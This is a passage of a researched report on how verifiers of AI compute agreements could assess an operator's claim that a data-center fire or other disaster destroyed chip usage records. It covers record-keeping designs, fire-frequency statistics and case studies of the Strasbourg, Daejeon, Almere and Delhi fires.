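# Judging claims that a data-center disaster destroyed AI chip usage records

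## What usage records are and how a disaster could hide their loss

A usage record, or log, is a record of what an AI chip or cluster of chips did and when. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialized chips that run for weeks or months. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that rules on AI development rely on records of what those chips do, much as tax rules rely on financial accounts. The company or government body that runs the data center, called the operator, would keep the records. A verifier, such as an inspector, regulator or treaty body, would check them.

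A fire, flood or power failure at a data center can destroy records from many servers at once (a mass log loss). The 2021 fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud's Strasbourg site destroyed customers' files in this way. An operator could blame such an event for missing records that it had in fact deleted or never kept. A disaster claim is a statement, true or false, that a disaster destroyed usage records. No verifier is known to have faced one about AI chips, so the evidence on how to judge such claims comes from ordinary facility accidents and from inspectors, insurers and courts that have dealt with other kinds of lost records.

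### What a record would contain

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100 or one of Google's TPUs. Many accelerators are also called GPUs, after the graphics processors they descend from. A conventional processor, the host CPU, loads programs onto each accelerator and handles its storage. Fast network links join hundreds or thousands of accelerators into a cluster. Their work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOPs per second at a precision common in training.

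At its simplest, a usage record is a line in a ledger: which chips, for whom, from when to when. Cloud companies already keep such lines in order to send bills. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits that combine billing records with allocation logs and, where available, readings such as power draw. For each customer the cloud company would work out:

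computation (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. If 1,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, run at 40% utilization for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), they perform 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000, or about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just over the 10^24 FLOP limit above which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit a training run altogether. A thousand chips fill only a small part of a large data center, so losing a month of records from that part could hide a serious violation.

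A total does not show which model the chips were training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a record that does. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its lowest layer of software, briefly halts the chip and copies the weights from its memory. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If the timing were predictable, an operator could load decoy weights just before each copy. The host CPU saves the full copy in the operator's own storage, and the firmware computes a hash of it, a short digest that in practice no other data would produce. The operator also keeps a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The verifier later tests whether that transcript leads to weights that match the digest. In the paper's worked example, the firmware copies each chip's weights about once every ten days.

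*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which chips sign certificates stating which code and data went into a given model. So a fairly complete record would hold the chip's serial number or signing key, the time, the amount of computation and a digest of the model.

### Where the records would sit

Shavit allows two places for the digest. The firmware can write it to on-chip memory that nothing else can alter, or the chip can sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts, then wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. In both cases the full weights and the transcript stay with the operator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same division of data. Its design, which nobody has yet built, taps the cables between a cluster and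 the outside world and passes the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The operator must store the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires.

This division protects trade secrets, and it also determines what evidence a verifier would have left after a fire. From the hashes, the verifier would know that records had existed, how many there were and what times they came from, and it could detect a substitute if the operator later offered one. Because a hash can't be reversed, it could not learn what the burned data contained. The verifier could therefore rule out the claim that there was never anything to record, but not determine whether the lost material was innocent.

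Baker and colleagues list other ways to keep records, which a disaster would affect differently. A chip could securely store a count of the certificates it has issued, and an inspector who found the chip intact could compare that count with the certificates the operator handed over. Certificates could instead stay in the working memory of chips that are kept powered on, but then even a short blackout would erase them. Baker and colleagues also suggest that operators might keep sensitive data for only a few days when nothing looks wrong, so some records may have been properly deleted before a disaster. A tap on the links inside a cluster could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so operators could store only samples of the traffic.

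*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more resilient design. Each accelerator would keep a running tally of the operations behind its output, including those done by the accelerators that sent it data. This avoids a separate step of adding up operations across the whole cluster, which gets complicated when accelerators drop out unexpectedly. Chips that survived a fire might therefore hold part of the destroyed chips' tally.

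Whether two copies can be destroyed together depends on the building. The servers stand in racks in a server hall, a large cooled room. Electrical equipment is usually in a separate power room. This room holds the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that keeps the data center running when mains power fails, typically for the few minutes that generators need to start. Many newer UPS units use lithium-ion batteries, which can go into thermal runaway, where an overheating cell sets off reactions that produce more heat and ignites the cell next to it. Such fires are hard to put out, and smoke and water can ruin servers that the flames never reach.

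A failure domain is the set of equipment that a single event can destroy. It may be a room, a building or a whole campus. A backup in the same hall as the original is in the same failure domain, but a digest on the verifier's server in another city is outside it, as is a copy that the operator has already sent to a distant site (replication).

### What a verifier would do with them

Most schemes use the records for compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the verifier test the registry, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. The thousand chips in the example above run for 720,000 chip-hours in a month. If a fire destroys the records for that month, all 720,000 chip-hours become unexplained, whatever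 the chips were doing.

Under the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier would check only a sample of the records, picking stored hashes at random and demanding the data behind them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so 3,200 challenges give a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in a thousand.

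Shavit applies similar reasoning to the chips. An inspector picks some at random and, for each, confirms the serial number, reads the digests and looks for tampering. For an owner of 100,000 chips, about 770 such checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10^25 FLOP within 30 days. All these figures assume random selection from the full set. A disaster removes a block of chips and records from the set, and a dishonest operator would make sure the incriminating ones were in that block.

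Both Shavit and Baker et al. would let a verifier treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do. That rule doesn't help the verifier judge a disaster claim, because an operator whose server hall has burned down claims to be unable to comply rather than refusing.

### Proposals and practice

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include reports of compute use, and four include verification mechanisms on the chip. Inspectors would need the chips' usage records. One of the eight proposals, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), notes that visits to data centers could probably detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept activity logs. That seems right, because chips look much the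 same whatever they are computing.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is among the most demanding proposals. The United States and China would lead it, any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Its drafters concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the hardware report its computation both to its custodian and directly to an international agency, so the verifier would have its own copy of the records from the start.

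No agreement of this kind was in force by December 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records and metadata as usable now, while on-chip meters still need research. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers meant those counters for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that a proper version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

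US export controls come closest to a working regime. According to Avellar and Grunewald, data centers with a particular standing authorization to receive US chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. They call their own proposed audits of computation "novel", meaning that nobody yet carries them out. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require tracking chips through facility inspections, company attestations or location signals. In mid-November 2026 it was still a candidate for inclusion in the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The inventory and tracking rules concern where chips are and would produce no record of what the chips computed.

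In a laboratory test, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single GPU and compared the current with recordings of the work that the operator had declared. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. A sensor like this would give the verifier a record that the operator does not write, though the evidence so far comes from one chip. A verifier assessing a disaster claim today would mostly be asking for ordinary business records, such as job schedules, bills and power readings.

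### Five explanations of a disaster claim

Suppose an operator reports that a fire destroyed three months of usage records. The report may be true, or it may be false in one of four ways.

| Explanation | What happened | Checks that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Honest loss | A real disaster destroyed the records, as the operator says | Comparison of the gap with the backup schedule; outside records of the missing period |
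| Invented disaster | Nothing happened, or nothing that could destroy records | Site visit; emergency-service, power and satellite records |
| Exaggerated loss | A real disaster destroyed less than the operator says | Count of the hardware; recovery of data from drives; insurance claim |
| Later deletion | A real accident spared some records and the operator then deleted them | Early sealing of the site; access logs; copies held elsewhere |
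| Deliberate disaster | Someone caused the disaster in order to destroy the records | Investigation of where and how the fire began; its timing |

A false claim of a large disaster is probably the easiest to expose, because a large fire would bring a fire brigade, cut off customers and leave a ruined building. False claims of small events are the greater risk, since a burst pipe or a brief electrical fault in one room may leave no trace outside the building.

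Exaggeration is harder to catch because most of the story is true. The building did burn, and the dispute is over which drives were in it and what they held, including whether the missing records ever existed. The hardware may also be fake. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged smuggling scheme involved staging non-working replica servers for inspectors, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China. An inspector can test whether a suspicious server works, but that test can't distinguish a burned replica from a burned real server.

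If an operator deletes records after an accidental fire, an investigator who asks only what started the fire will miss the deletion. The useful facts are who could reach the surviving drives between the accident and the verifier's arrival, and what they did there. An operator could also wipe some surviving drives and falsely claim that the fire destroyed others.

A fire set to destroy records could also destroy expensive chips and kill people. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, which puts a thousand at about $31 million. Still, an operator could limit the damage to a storage room, and a government might accept the losses. An outside attacker or an employee acting alone may also have set the fire, so proof of arson does not by itself prove that the operator was responsible.

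An accident can destroy evidence of a violation, so showing that the loss was accidental does not show whether the operator followed the rules. An operator could have been training a forbidden model when a fire in its power room destroyed the records, and its disaster claim would still be true. To find out what the chips had been doing, the verifier would need records from outside the failure domain.

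## How often disasters destroy many servers at once

Public reports suggest that one or two major data-center fires have occurred worldwide each year since 2010. There are more than 10,000 data centers, so the risk to any one of them is small, but a verifier that monitored several hundred for a decade could easily encounter a genuine case. Nobody keeps a complete count, and existing counts cover fires and outages rather than lost data.

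### Counts from public reports

The Energy Incident Register is a public online database of accidents at power and grid facilities, including data centers. In October 2026 it held 93 data-center incidents from 26 countries since 2010, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026). Fires and overheating accounted for 52 of them, and the register classed 18 of those as major. UPS equipment or battery rooms were involved in 22 of the 93 incidents, and backup generators in 15. In 53 cases the published reports did not identify the equipment at fault.

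DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* took its headline from the register's count of eight incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to October. Soon afterwards the register grew to 174 incidents, only 50 of them from 2024 or later, so nearly all the additions were older events. With these included, the average rises from about 9 incidents a year before 2024 to 18 a year since, instead of from about 3 to 17. Much of the apparent surge therefore came from gaps in the older entries, and further searching might shrink it again.

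Recent entries are also unsettled. The Energy Incident Register labels a November 2026 entry, *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026), "provisional", which means that the editors worked from first reports and may revise it. The damage figure is the register's own estimate. In mid-October, ServerNews noted that the register had not yet entered incidents at two Russian data centers.

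Coverage also varies by country. The first version had 33 incidents in the United States and 14 in the United Kingdom. A commercial directory, Data Center Map's *Data Centers*, lists 11,102 data centers worldwide, including 4,088 in the United States and 509 in the United Kingdom. The US share of incidents (35%) is close to its share of sites (37%), but the UK has 15% of the incidents and under 5% of the sites. This is probably because the register, which states damage in pounds, covers the UK more completely, rather than because British data centers are three times as dangerous. If data centers everywhere had incidents at the British rate, the worldwide total would be about 305 instead of 93.

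DCD's *How frequent are data center fires and how damaging* describes an older count that used a similar method, a search for published reports from June 2003 to March 2021. The search found 31 reports, of which 20 were confirmed fires and seven had no confirming data. The rest concerned buildings under construction or fire-suppression systems that had gone off without a fire. The article's average of 1.5 major fires a year seems to include the seven unconfirmed reports. The confirmed fires alone average 1.1 a year, almost the same rate as the register's 18 major fires in 16.75 years. This agreement only weakly supports the register's rate, because both counts rely on press reports and cover many of the same years.

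### Uptime Institute's figures

Uptime Institute is a company that certifies data centers and advises their operators. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) combines a spring 2025 survey of more than 800 operators, an early 2026 survey of more than 450 operators and 500 vendors, and a database of publicly reported outages, which gained 122 entries in 2025. The report rates outages from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe).

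Half of the operators in the 2025 survey had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years, and about one in 20 had suffered one they rated serious or severe. Of 96 respondents, 45% named power as the main cause of their data center's latest impactful outage. No other cause, including fire, accounted for more than 14%. The sample is small enough that one respondent changes a share by about a percentage point. These figures also measure the share of outages caused by fire, not how often a given site has a fire.

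Uptime expects 10 to 20 events a year worldwide that cause serious or severe losses or disruption, based on its public database, though elsewhere the same analysis gives 15 to 20. Few of these are physical disasters. Of the ten severe outages from 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues list, four came from software or configuration errors, three from ransomware, two from fires and one from a cooling failure.

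Uptime Institute has changed its view of whether major data center fires are becoming more common. Its *Major data center fire highlights criticality of IT services* (2022) counted 14 high-profile outages from fire or fire suppression since 2020 and found no increase relative to the number of data centers. By 2026, Donnellan and colleagues found that major fires had become gradually more frequent and that lithium-ion batteries in UPS units had clearly contributed. They cautioned that rapid construction may explain part of the rise. If construction explains all of it, the number of fires will grow while the risk at each site stays the same.

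### Outages, damaged buildings and destroyed data

The counts mix three outcomes: outages that stop a service, fires or floods that ruin part of the building or its equipment, and the destruction of stored data. Only the third can excuse missing records, and the first two can happen without it. For example, if a data center's cooling fails for eleven hours, the operator loses computing time, but the drives normally keep their data.

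Uptime's list of ten severe outages for 2025 mentions permanent loss of stored data in only one entry, a battery fire at a South Korean government facility. Excluding the 2021 Strasbourg fire, fires in DCD's older count put data centers out of action for 17.5 hours on average. A building that reopens within a day has probably not lost most of its servers. Even when damage is extensive, it can be unclear whether data was lost. Uptime Institute's *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks* (2026) reported only "possibly loss of data" after a June 2026 fire in a New Delhi battery room.

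Fire protection can itself cause outages. According to an Uptime analysis that DCD republished after the Strasbourg fire, accidental discharges of suppression systems had recently caused more serious disruption than fires had. An operator could truthfully report an accidental discharge and still have no excuse for a gap in its records.

None of these sources sorts its events by whether stored data survived. The best available substitute is the number of major fires, which probably overstates how often fires destroy data.

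### A rate per site

The yearly risk to one site is the number of major fires divided by the number of years and the number of sites. If 10,000 data centers existed throughout the period, then

18 ÷ (16.75 × 10,000) ≈ 0.000107, or about 1 in 9,300 per site per year.

A verifier that monitored 500 sites for ten years should expect about 0.54 major fires (5,000 site-years × 0.000107 fires per site-year). If fires occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.54), or 42%.

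The 10,000 is a round guess, and published totals differ because they count different things. Data Center Map has 11,102 listings, but it explains that one location can have several, such as one for a campus and one for each building on it. A later total from the same directory, for August 2026, was over 12,250, according to 1440 (2026). The database of 451 Research covers more than 13,000 facilities, including cryptocurrency mines. ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024) forecast 6,111 public data centers by the end of 2025, counting only colocation sites, which rent space to many customers, and very large "hyperscale" sites.

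| Source of the number of sites | Sites | Yearly risk per site | Expected major fires, 500 sites over ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round guess | 10,000 | 1 in 9,300 | 0.54 | 42% |
| Data Center Map | 11,102 | 1 in 10,300 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 1440 | 12,250 | 1 in 11,400 | 0.44 | 36% |
| 451 Research | 13,000 | 1 in 12,100 | 0.41 | 34% |
| ABI Research | 6,111 | 1 in 5,700 | 0.88 | 58% |

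The ABI figure fits the register least well because the register may include fires in private server buildings that ABI leaves out. With Data Center Map's count of 11,102, the chance is 38%.

All five rows treat the number of sites as constant since 2010, although it has grown fast. Mitchell's *Measuring Data Center Growth* found that the number of data centers listed in PeeringDB, a registry that network operators maintain themselves, had risen since July 2020 by 36% in Europe, 50% in the Americas and 115% in Asia. If there were fewer sites in the past, the same 18 fires imply a higher risk for each. If the average number since 2010 was half of today's 11,102, the yearly risk per site doubles to about 1 in 5,200 and the ten-year chance rises to 62%.

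The number of monitored sites matters just as much. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) puts the number of data centers run by neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI) at 696 in 2026. Monitoring all of them for ten years would raise the chance from 38% to 49%. A treaty that also covered small clusters could include many more sites.

### How far the rate can be trusted

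Eighteen major fires are a small sample, and a process that produces 18 on average could easily have produced 12 or 25 by chance. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from about 11 to 28 fires, so the ten-year chance for 500 sites could be anywhere from 25% to 53%.

The register's revision could matter more. If major fires are the same share of the 174 incidents as of the original 93, there were about 34, and the chance rises to 60%. On the same assumption, the incidents since 2024 alone imply about 3.5 major fires a year and a chance of about 80%. The 60% and 80% estimates may be too high, because the older events that the editors missed at first were perhaps less serious.

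Counting unreported fires also raises the estimate. In 2021 Uptime had details of 25 data-center fires, according to the analysis in DCD. Of these, 14 were public and 11 came from the confidential database in which Uptime's members share incidents. Equinix's *Keep Your Data Center Systems Operational and Reduce Fire Risk* (2021) notes that those 11 were the only fires among more than 8,000 abnormal incidents that members had reported since 1994. If the same proportion of fires were public everywhere, the true number would be about 1.8 times the public number. The factor is probably smaller for major fires, which are harder to hide, though new buildings may be an exception. Donnellan and colleagues warn that their public database might miss even a major fire if it broke out while a data center was being commissioned, before it had users to notice.

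Counting fires that spared the servers makes the estimate too high. If, for illustration, only half of the 18 major fires destroyed stored data, the expected number of data-destroying fires over ten years would fall from 0.48 to 0.24, and the chance of at least one would fall from 38% to 21%. Copies at other sites would further lower the chance of losing the data.

This history comes mainly from ordinary data centers. Donnellan and colleagues largely leave out large AI training sites because most opened only recently, and they say the causes and frequency of failures there are not yet well understood. Companies built some of these sites quickly, on the model of cryptocurrency mines, with little backup equipment, although newer ones tend to have more. A site with fewer batteries may be less likely to burn but more likely to lose power. Because of shortages, some owners have bought second-hand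 or substitute electrical parts, which Uptime believes contributed to several failures.

AI sites may have a higher fire risk than other data centers. Texas A&M University's *AI’s growing footprint raises fire safety challenges for data centers* (2026) reports that researchers there found large battery banks and high power density make thermal runaway more likely, and that they called for better reporting of fires. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes batteries, generators and cooling units that wear out early or malfunction because AI workloads draw power unevenly. Neither source gives a rate, so any adjustment for AI sites would be a guess.

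The formula's weakest assumption is that disasters strike buildings independently. A war or a storm can hit several data centers at once, and a defect in a widely used battery model can start fires in otherwise unrelated buildings. Data centers can also share a power grid, and Donnellan and colleagues report near misses in which very large data centers could have contributed to major grid failures. Monitored buildings on one campus may also be vulnerable to the same local failure.

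Such links affect how losses cluster more than they affect the average number of losses. Suppose that every disaster strikes three monitored sites at once, while the risk to each site stays the same. The expected number of damaged sites over ten years is still 0.48, but the expected number of disasters is only 0.16, and the chance of at least one disaster falls from 38% to 15%. Each disaster, however, puts three sets of records at risk. If fires were independent, the chance that two or more of the 500 sites would have major fires in the same year would be only about 1 in 900. If an operator reports two fires in a year and both buildings used the same batteries, a verifier should not treat that figure as evidence against the operator.

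## What recent data-center fires destroyed and what survived

Investigators, operators and journalists have published enough detail about a few recent data-center fires to show, at least partly, how much data each one destroyed. Four of these fires, in France, South Korea, the Netherlands and India, had very different results. The French fire destroyed more than 14,000 servers, while the Dutch one lasted 12 hours without any reported damage to a server. Verifiers can use these cases to learn what a genuine loss looks like and how reliable the first reports of it are.

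### Strasbourg, March 2021

OVHcloud's Strasbourg site had four working data-center buildings, SBG1 to SBG4, and a fifth under construction. At 00:35 on 10 March 2021, fires started almost simultaneously in two ground-floor rooms of SBG2, one holding a UPS and the other the lead-acid batteries connected to it. The fullest account is *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French office that investigates industrial accidents. BEA-RI could not establish the cause.

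Several features of SBG2 helped the fire spread. OVHcloud had designed the six-level building to cool its servers with outside air. Smoke also moved through it easily, setting off detectors on every level within 15 minutes. The floors were wooden, with a coating rated to hold back fire for one hour. None of the site's buildings had an automatic extinguishing system, and the only hydrant supplied too little water. By about 02:00 all of SBG2 was on fire.

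Firefighters could not use large amounts of water until the power was off, and a data center is hard to switch off because it has several sources of power. The order to cut the supply came at 00:58. OVHcloud's staff disabled the backup power in SBG2 at 01:13 and in the other buildings at 01:28. The grid company cut the mains at 01:50, 75 minutes after the first alarm. (DCD's English summary gives 01:30, but the original report has 01:50.) The batteries kept supplying current, and SBG2 was still live at 02:14. BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe from about 02:30, although the same report's timeline of the firefighters' work shows current on the site until 03:28. Making the site safe therefore took about two to three hours. Servers in the unburned buildings could have kept running and sending copies elsewhere for more than an hour after the fire began.

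OVHcloud's *Laatste informatie ons terrein in Straatsburg* (2021), a log of the company's public updates, lists 14,046 servers destroyed in SBG2. SBG1, a three-level stack of shipping containers, lost four of its 12 rooms. SBG3 was as close to the fire as SBG1, but a block of stairs and walls rated to resist fire for two hours separated it from the fire. Its server rooms survived, even though some fire doors had stayed open during the evacuation. SBG4 did not burn. A fireboat arrived shortly before 03:00, and BEA-RI thinks the neighboring buildings would probably have suffered more without it.

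All four buildings lost power. The fire and the shutdown disrupted about 120,000 services, by OVHcloud's count, and DCD (2021) reported that about 65,000 customers were affected.

How much data a customer lost depended mainly on where the copies were. OVHcloud's *Status and backup by service in our Strasbourg data centers (SBG)* lists what the company could and could not recover as of 20 April 2021. Every physical server that customers rented in SBG2 was beyond recovery. Many of those customers could back up their data to OVHcloud's site in Roubaix, another French city, and those backups survived, but customers had to activate the option themselves. Customers who used a managed backup service in SBG1 or SBG2 lost the backups stored there.

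Some data was lost even though most of it was in a building that survived. OVHcloud kept its own backups of many virtual servers in an archive spread over two buildings, with 32% in SBG2 and 68% in SBG3, and it listed the whole archive as non-recoverable. This is probably because large storage systems often split each file into fragments stored on different machines, and a file can't be rebuilt if too many of its fragments are lost. Another storage service had only 0.5% of its data in SBG2, and OVHcloud scheduled it to reopen from 30 March. A verifier who finds an operator's storage racks intact therefore can't assume that the records on them are readable.

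The same list shows that a service can be lost even if its servers did not burn. It marks a service in room 62D of SBG1 as non-recoverable, but DCD reported that OVHcloud would move the servers from that room to SBG4. According to the list, those servers held no data of their own, so they presumably relied on storage in a room that had burned. A verifier would therefore need an inventory of destroyed equipment as well as the operator's list of lost services.

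Customers with copies elsewhere lost little. OVHcloud's email services lost no data. Most kept their mailboxes at other sites, and the one that kept them in SBG3, where the server rooms survived, also had backups elsewhere. The chess website Lichess restored a backup from another data center and lost 24 hours of puzzle history. But the news agency AFP reported that the fire had knocked out 25 servers for *Rust*, a game by the studio Facepunch, and that all data on players' progress was gone. Vice reported that European players had to start again.

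Records of the fire itself also survived. BEA-RI's investigators had surveillance images of the first flames in both rooms, a log of when each smoke detector went off, and temperature readings from the second floor of SBG2 up to about 01:40, when the sensor reached its limit. These systems must have stored their data somewhere the fire did not reach, or sent it there in time. An operator that has lost its usage records to a fire may therefore still have a minute-by-minute record of the fire. If that record is missing too, a verifier should ask where the operator kept the alarm and camera data.

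OVHcloud's account of the damage changed over the following weeks. On 11 March the company said the fire had not affected SBG3, but more than 80 specialists later cleaned soot from the servers there, up to 600 or 700 a day. OVHcloud also planned at first to restart SBG1, but it abandoned the building after smoke appeared in one of its battery rooms on 19 March. Just after the fire, it told AFP that 12,000 to 16,000 customers were affected, which is at most a quarter of the later figure. The fire started at 00:47 according to the company's updates and at 00:35 according to BEA-RI's report.

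None of these changes suggests bad faith. OVHcloud's teams had no access to the site for part of the first day for safety reasons, and SBG2 was still too unstable to enter when BEA-RI's investigators visited the day after the fire.

Later statements about recovery also need careful reading, because a customer who receives a new, empty server has service again but not their old data. According to BTW Media, OVHcloud's 2021 stock-market registration document dated the full restoration of service to the beginning of May. In the same document, the company acknowledged that some customers had permanently lost data.

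### Daejeon, September 2025

The National Information Resources Service runs computer systems for the South Korean government. On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion UPS batteries caught fire at its data center in Daejeon while contractors were moving them away from the servers. The batteries had stood within 60 centimeters of live servers, according to *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (Talib, 2025), an analysis for Uptime Institute.

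Sources disagree about where the fire began. Talib writes that the first battery to ignite was already in the basement. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* places the fire in a data center on the fifth floor. The damage fits the fifth floor better, because the systems that burned were in a single server room, 7-1. A fire that started in the basement would probably have seriously damaged the floors in between.

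The fire lasted about 22 hours and took more than 200 firefighters to put out. According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), state auditors found that the center had failed to take proper steps to contain it. Its staff had asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment, for fear that it would damage the network.

According to a count in early October, 647 systems had stopped, including 96 (about 15%) that the fire had destroyed. The other 551 were down but had not burned. A "system" here is something like a government website or database, and it may run on one server or many, so we can't tell from these figures how many machines burned.

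The worst loss was the G-Drive, a shared store for officials' working documents. It held about 858 terabytes and had no copy anywhere else. Reports differ on how many people lost files. The Asia Business Daily's 2 October article gives 125,000 actual users, while its *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), based on data from a member of parliament's office, gives about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies. Perhaps 191,000 people had accounts and 125,000 of them used the drive, but that is a guess. The drive's size is less disputed, and Talib also gives 858 terabytes.

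The government said the G-Drive had no external backup because its high-capacity, low-performance storage made one impossible. AI operators could face a similar problem. A tap on the links inside an AI cluster, producing a terabyte every ten seconds, would generate 858 terabytes in less than two and a half hours. An honest operator might well keep its bulkiest records in one place, but size would not excuse a failure to back up digests or job schedules, which are small enough to copy easily.

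Some data survived even though the system that held it was destroyed. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server ready to take over, and only 28 of the 647 systems at the center did. A standby server restores a service quickly, but a system without one may still have a copy of its data at another site. The center had remote backups for 352 of the 647 systems (54%). It said it backed up more than 60% of major system data every day, though The Asia Business Daily reported that cases of data loss kept emerging. The newspaper's two articles identify only one of the 96 systems, the G-Drive, as a total loss.

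Some of the G-Drive's contents probably survived in another form. Officials also stored documents for approval and reporting in a separate system called Onnara, so an interior ministry director believed all final government reports had survived. Drafts and working files would be gone. The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly kept all its work on the G-Drive and was hit hard. Similarly, if an operator had sent its monthly compute totals to head office but kept the underlying logs in the building that burned, the verifier would have the totals but no way to check them.

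By the morning of 2 October the government had restored only 110 of the 647 systems, and full service took 95 days. The center's first damage estimate was far too low. The auditors' figure a year later was nearly six times as large, though part of the increase may be due to their including social costs. The government's early statement that the G-Drive was completely lost has proved more reliable, as Talib still described the loss as permanent in November 2025.

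### Almere, May 2026

NorthC is a data-center company whose customers install their own equipment in its buildings. On 7 May 2026, at about 08:45, a fire started at its site in Almere, near Amsterdam. According to NorthC's dated updates, *Fire in our data center in Almere* (2026), the fire was at the rear of the building, where the technical equipment stood. The fire brigade needed about 12 hours to bring it under control.

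The fire wrecked the power supply of one of the site's two buildings, which needed new transformers and UPS units. It did not reach the other building's technical room. NorthC's first inspection found little smoke in the server halls, and the company credited the building's fire compartments, which are sections separated by fire-resistant walls and doors.

The Stack (2026) found no reports of damage to servers or data carriers, but the disruption was severe because NorthC had switched off the power on emergency services' orders. IBM's cloud services in its "Amsterdam 03" region went down, including storage and backup, and Utrecht University closed most of its buildings. For several days, customers could not reach data that very probably still existed. An operator in that position could truthfully say that its usage records were unavailable, and a verifier would need to ask whether the operator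 meant they were destroyed.

The evidence that no data was lost is good but incomplete. The Stack last updated its article on 11 May, two days before customers began switching their equipment back on, and a drive that loses power suddenly can fail to restart. NorthC mentioned no lost data in its later updates, through 23 July, but the equipment belonged to its customers, so it may not have known about every failed drive.

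NorthC's account changed mainly on timing. On 8 May the company expected to restore power and cooling within 72 hours. A critical component arrived late, and temporary power came on at 09:30 on 13 May, about 114 hours after the company gave that estimate. The undamaged building was back on grid power by 29 May. NorthC planned to return the whole site to normal grid power on 17 July, ten weeks after the fire.

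### Delhi, June 2026

Early on 5 June 2026, a fire broke out at a New Delhi data center operated by the Singaporean company STT GDC and leased by Tata Communications. Delhi's fire authorities said the fire was in lithium battery units, according to Reuters' *Tata unit says ‘extensive damage’ from fire at Delhi data centre hampers* (2026). Television pictures from inside showed collapsed ceiling panels, and server racks and electrical equipment that appeared completely burned. Reuters did not report how many rooms or servers were destroyed.

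On 15 June, a Tata Communications subsidiary wrote to Matrix Cellular, a customer that sells SIM cards for international travel, that the severe damage presented "significant challenges" to recovering its data. Matrix's chief executive told Reuters that the company might have lost more than 20 years of operational and business data. He doubted that a backup existed, because nobody had restored one after 20 days.

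Five days after the Reuters report, Tata had recovered most of the affected customers' data, according to a statement to India's National Stock Exchange quoted in w.media's *Tata Communications recovers majority of data following Next-Gen Tower fire* (2026). Only "limited cases" still needed checking and rebuilding. Some customers who had spread their systems over several locations had no disruption.

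Neither company was neutral, since Matrix had reason to press its supplier in public and Tata had reason to reassure investors. "A majority" could mean just over half of the data or nearly all of it, and the quoted statement did not name the customers whose cases remained open. Tata may have recovered Matrix's data, or Matrix may have been one of the limited cases. Still, the chief executive's argument was weaker than it sounded, because a backup can take more than 20 days to restore if the machines that would receive it have burned, and data can sometimes be recovered from damaged equipment without any backup.

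Another customer, the internet provider R2 Net, told Reuters that the fire had affected tracking data that law enforcement used to monitor illegal activity online. As with AI chip usage records, a private company held the data and public authorities relied on it. Reuters did not report whether R2 Net had a copy elsewhere or later recovered the data.

### Comparing the four fires

| Fire | Where it began | What it destroyed | Data lost for good | How the first account changed |
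|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | UPS and battery rooms | One building and four rooms of another | Servers without distant copies; a shared archive | Affected customers rose from at most 16,000 to about 65,000 |
| Daejeon | UPS batteries | 96 systems in one server room | 858-terabyte document store | Damage estimate rose nearly sixfold |
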